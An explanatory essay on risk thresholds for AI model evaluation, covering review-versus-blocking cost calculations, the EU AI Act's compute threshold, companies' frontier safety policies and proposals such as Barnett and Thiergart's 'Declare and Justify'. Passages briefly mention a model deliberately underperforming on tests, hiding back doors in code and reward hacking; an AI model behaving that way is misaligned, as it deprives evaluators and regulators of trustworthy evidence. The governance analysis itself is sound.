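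### Reviewing and blocking

The right threshold p depends on the action's downsides and how much harm it prevents. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Only patients with a heart attack risk above 10% should take it, because at that risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, which equals the rate of side effects. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would fall to 5%.

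Suppose a risky model would do $100 million of harm. A review costs $2 million and prevents 80% of the harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model is risky is above 2/80, or 2.5%. Blocking the model prevents all the harm but costs its developer and customers $50 million, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. A flagged model has a 17% chance of being risky, which is well above the threshold for a review but below the threshold for blocking.

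The review can also provide the evidence needed to justify blocking a model. A flagged model's odds of being risky are 4:19, so the review must multiply them by more than 4.75 to make the model more likely risky than not. A positive result on a second test with 80% sensitivity and specificity multiplies them by only 4, even if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests use the same prompts or the same grader, they will probably share some errors, and the second will add less evidence.

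Testing is a burden that can outweigh a small benefit. To measure it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many cases you would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If a regulator would test 50 models to find one risky model, the burden is 1/50 of a risky model per test, or 2 risky models per 100 tests. Subtracting this leaves a net benefit of 1.0 at p = 5% but slightly less than zero at p = 10%.

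Poor calibration can also lead to the wrong decision. Vickers and colleagues imagine a score that understates every patient's risk tenfold, so a man with a 40% risk hears it is 4% and declines a biopsy he needs. A developer who compared OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking with a fixed limit could have made the same mistake.

### Europe's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act flags models largely by how much computation went into training them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text as of July 27, 2026), a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers with decimals. The Commission can also designate a model using other criteria. According to Better Regulation's *Annex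 XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities.

This flag leads to review and extra duties, but doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. The European Commission can also correct both wrong flags and missed models. Under the procedure on its *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but must prove it. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the Commission can designate it anyway, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Under separate powers in force since August 2, 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their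 developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available measure for choosing which models deserve a closer look. It suits a first screen because it correlates with capability and risk, and regulators can measure it early and have outsiders verify it. A developer can estimate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. But every model above the threshold gets the same flag, so a buyer can't use compute to tell which of two leading developers has the riskier model.

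The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk. It treats systemic risk as a result of particularly high capabilities, and defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. So a threshold could identify the most advanced models perfectly without anyone knowing whether they do more harm than the rest. The Act gives no sensitivity or specificity for its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and nobody seems to have published either. Researchers would need to know which models turned out to pose systemic risks to calculate them.

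A fixed threshold will also get less accurate over time. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so the threshold will miss more of them. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold with models well behind the most advanced, which adds false alarms. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular reviews. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

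In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) writes that labelling too many models as risky burdens developers, especially small ones, and could slow innovation, while labelling too few leaves serious dangers unexamined. Vanschoren also warns against equating high capability with high risk, since a model less capable than the leading ones could still help with a cyberattack.

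Vanschoren proposes testing in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take a fairly cheap set of capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that did poorly on capability and raised no warnings would usually be exempt from further tests, unless developers meant them for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis. The others would take targeted tests for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The first stage needs high sensitivity above all, because a model it wrongly exempts will never reach the targeted tests. Vanschoren doesn't give an error rate for either stage, and describes many safety benchmarks as immature and limited in coverage.

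### Thresholds that companies set themselves

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of those policies set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold describes something a model could do, or help someone do, that would require stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's policy, a model reached the High level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them.

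Both definitions concern uplift, which a benchmark doesn't measure directly. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices would not have settled whether 2025 models crossed these thresholds, because its estimate of uplift was too uncertain and it compared AI with the 2025 internet instead of 2021 tools. Two companies with identical results could therefore classify their models differently without either breaking its own rules. xAI and Magic, an AI coding company, rely more on numerical benchmarks than most of the others, which makes their thresholds easier to check but doesn't show that they are set at the right level.

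OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for a model rated High. A model rated Critical, meaning that it could create a new kind of severe threat, needs them even during development. A false alarm at Critical may therefore interrupt research as well as sales, though a miss would also be much worse. The two levels need different values of p, but the policy's definitions don't include any.

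In 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model had behaved in internal tests. The same year, Anthropic raised its alignment-risk rating for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, mainly because it had become less sure of its own knowledge, but still released the models. Each kind of evidence seems appropriate to its decision, since raising a rating is much less disruptive than cancelling a release.

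Neither company seems to have published the probability of harm at which it would act, or how often its earlier classifications were wrong. The thresholds may still be sensible, but they rest on expert judgment.

### Reports that don't support their conclusions

Critics say companies often publish impressive test results and declare a model safe enough without explaining how the results support that conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet it put the model below the High threshold without saying what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind published a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research tasks, then changed it to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Anyone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

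Meta used weak methods to test a model's hacking skills. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests didn't support that conclusion. Using the same methods, Meta would also have cleared a dangerous model.

A company can add safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. If missing a risky model is 50 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard, the company should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is risky exceeds about 2%. A company that can't rule out a 5% chance should therefore act. Anthropic did something like this in 2025 when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because the model might have dangerous capabilities, although it hadn't shown that the model did.

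This reply is convincing for precautionary flags, but it doesn't justify a company clearing a model with weak tests, because capability scores are usually only lower bounds on what a model can do. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to reports that declare a model safe. Precaution also has drawbacks. Filters for biological questions can block legitimate researchers, and buyers can't use flags to choose between models if developers flag all of them.

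### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their safety tests, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. To conclude from poor test results that an existing model is safe, a developer has to assume that

- the testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm
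- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task
- the testers have brought out the model's full abilities

For a test to clear the models that fail it, its tasks must be necessary steps towards the harm. Any dangerous model would then pass, though some harmless models might too. If a model could cause the harm by a route the testers hadn't thought of, failing the test wouldn't prove it safe.

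Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the developers have enough expertise and better access to the model than the public has. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, because the model might notice routes that humans overlook, or it might deliberately do badly on the test.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. As an early warning, developers often look for a weaker ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the weaker ability always comes first and developers test often enough to notice it before further training produces the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently guarantee either. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code, but other abilities may emerge together.

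Under their proposal, development of a high-risk system would stop unless experts judged that the assumptions held with very high probability. Three independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to hold have only a 73% chance of all holding. To raise that chance to 95%, each would have to be about 98% likely. If nobody can justify the assumptions about models acting on their own, the rule would block every high-risk system. In the example of 100 models, that would be the best policy only if missing a risky model were more than 76 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe one, which may be true when the risk is a catastrophe but hardly when it is cheating at office work.

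A list of assumptions is useful even without such a strict rule, because critics can see what to test. In Meta's case, critics could easily have disproved a statement that the testers had brought out the model's full hacking ability. But the list doesn't provide an error rate, and reviewers can disagree about whether an assumption is reasonable, as the two groups of experts did over what Cybench scores mean.

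### Scoring developers' predictions

Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes having developers predict their own models' results on a regulator's new tests. The new tests could give the model different tools or ask about different chemical weapons from those in the original tests. A regulator can run many tests on one model, so it could measure a developer's accuracy before the model is released. If the tests were independent, about 50 would usually be enough to distinguish a developer who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing.

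A developer can be right more than half the time without understanding its model. If the model passes 90% of the tests, predicting a pass every time will be 90% accurate. Chan suggests comparing developers with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. A developer who can't predict better than that group has learned little from its own evaluations.

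Chan also suggests that underestimating a model's capabilities may deserve a heavier penalty than overestimating them, since it could lead to the release of a dangerous model. But if the penalty for wrongly predicting failure were nine times the penalty for wrongly predicting success, a developer would minimise its expected penalty by predicting success whenever it thought the chance of success was above 10%. The regulator would then get precautionary flags instead of the developer's honest opinion. Chan recognises this incentive and suggests that regulators also judge the developer's reasoning, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

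Another remedy would be to ask developers for probabilities and grade them with the Brier score or log-loss. Developers would then get their best expected score by reporting what they believed, and the regulator could apply its own threshold p. A regulator might order a review at a 5% chance that the model can do something dangerous, but wait for 50% before blocking the release.

Chan doubts that the exercise would always be worthwhile, because a developer unsure about its model could run more tests instead, and all developers might be about equally bad at predicting. If they were, the predictions wouldn't help a regulator decide which developer to trust, but they would still show how far to trust any developer's claims about untested conditions. The predictions couldn't reveal a danger that neither the regulator nor the developer had thought to test for, which is why Barnett and Thiergart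 put the search for possible harms first on their list.
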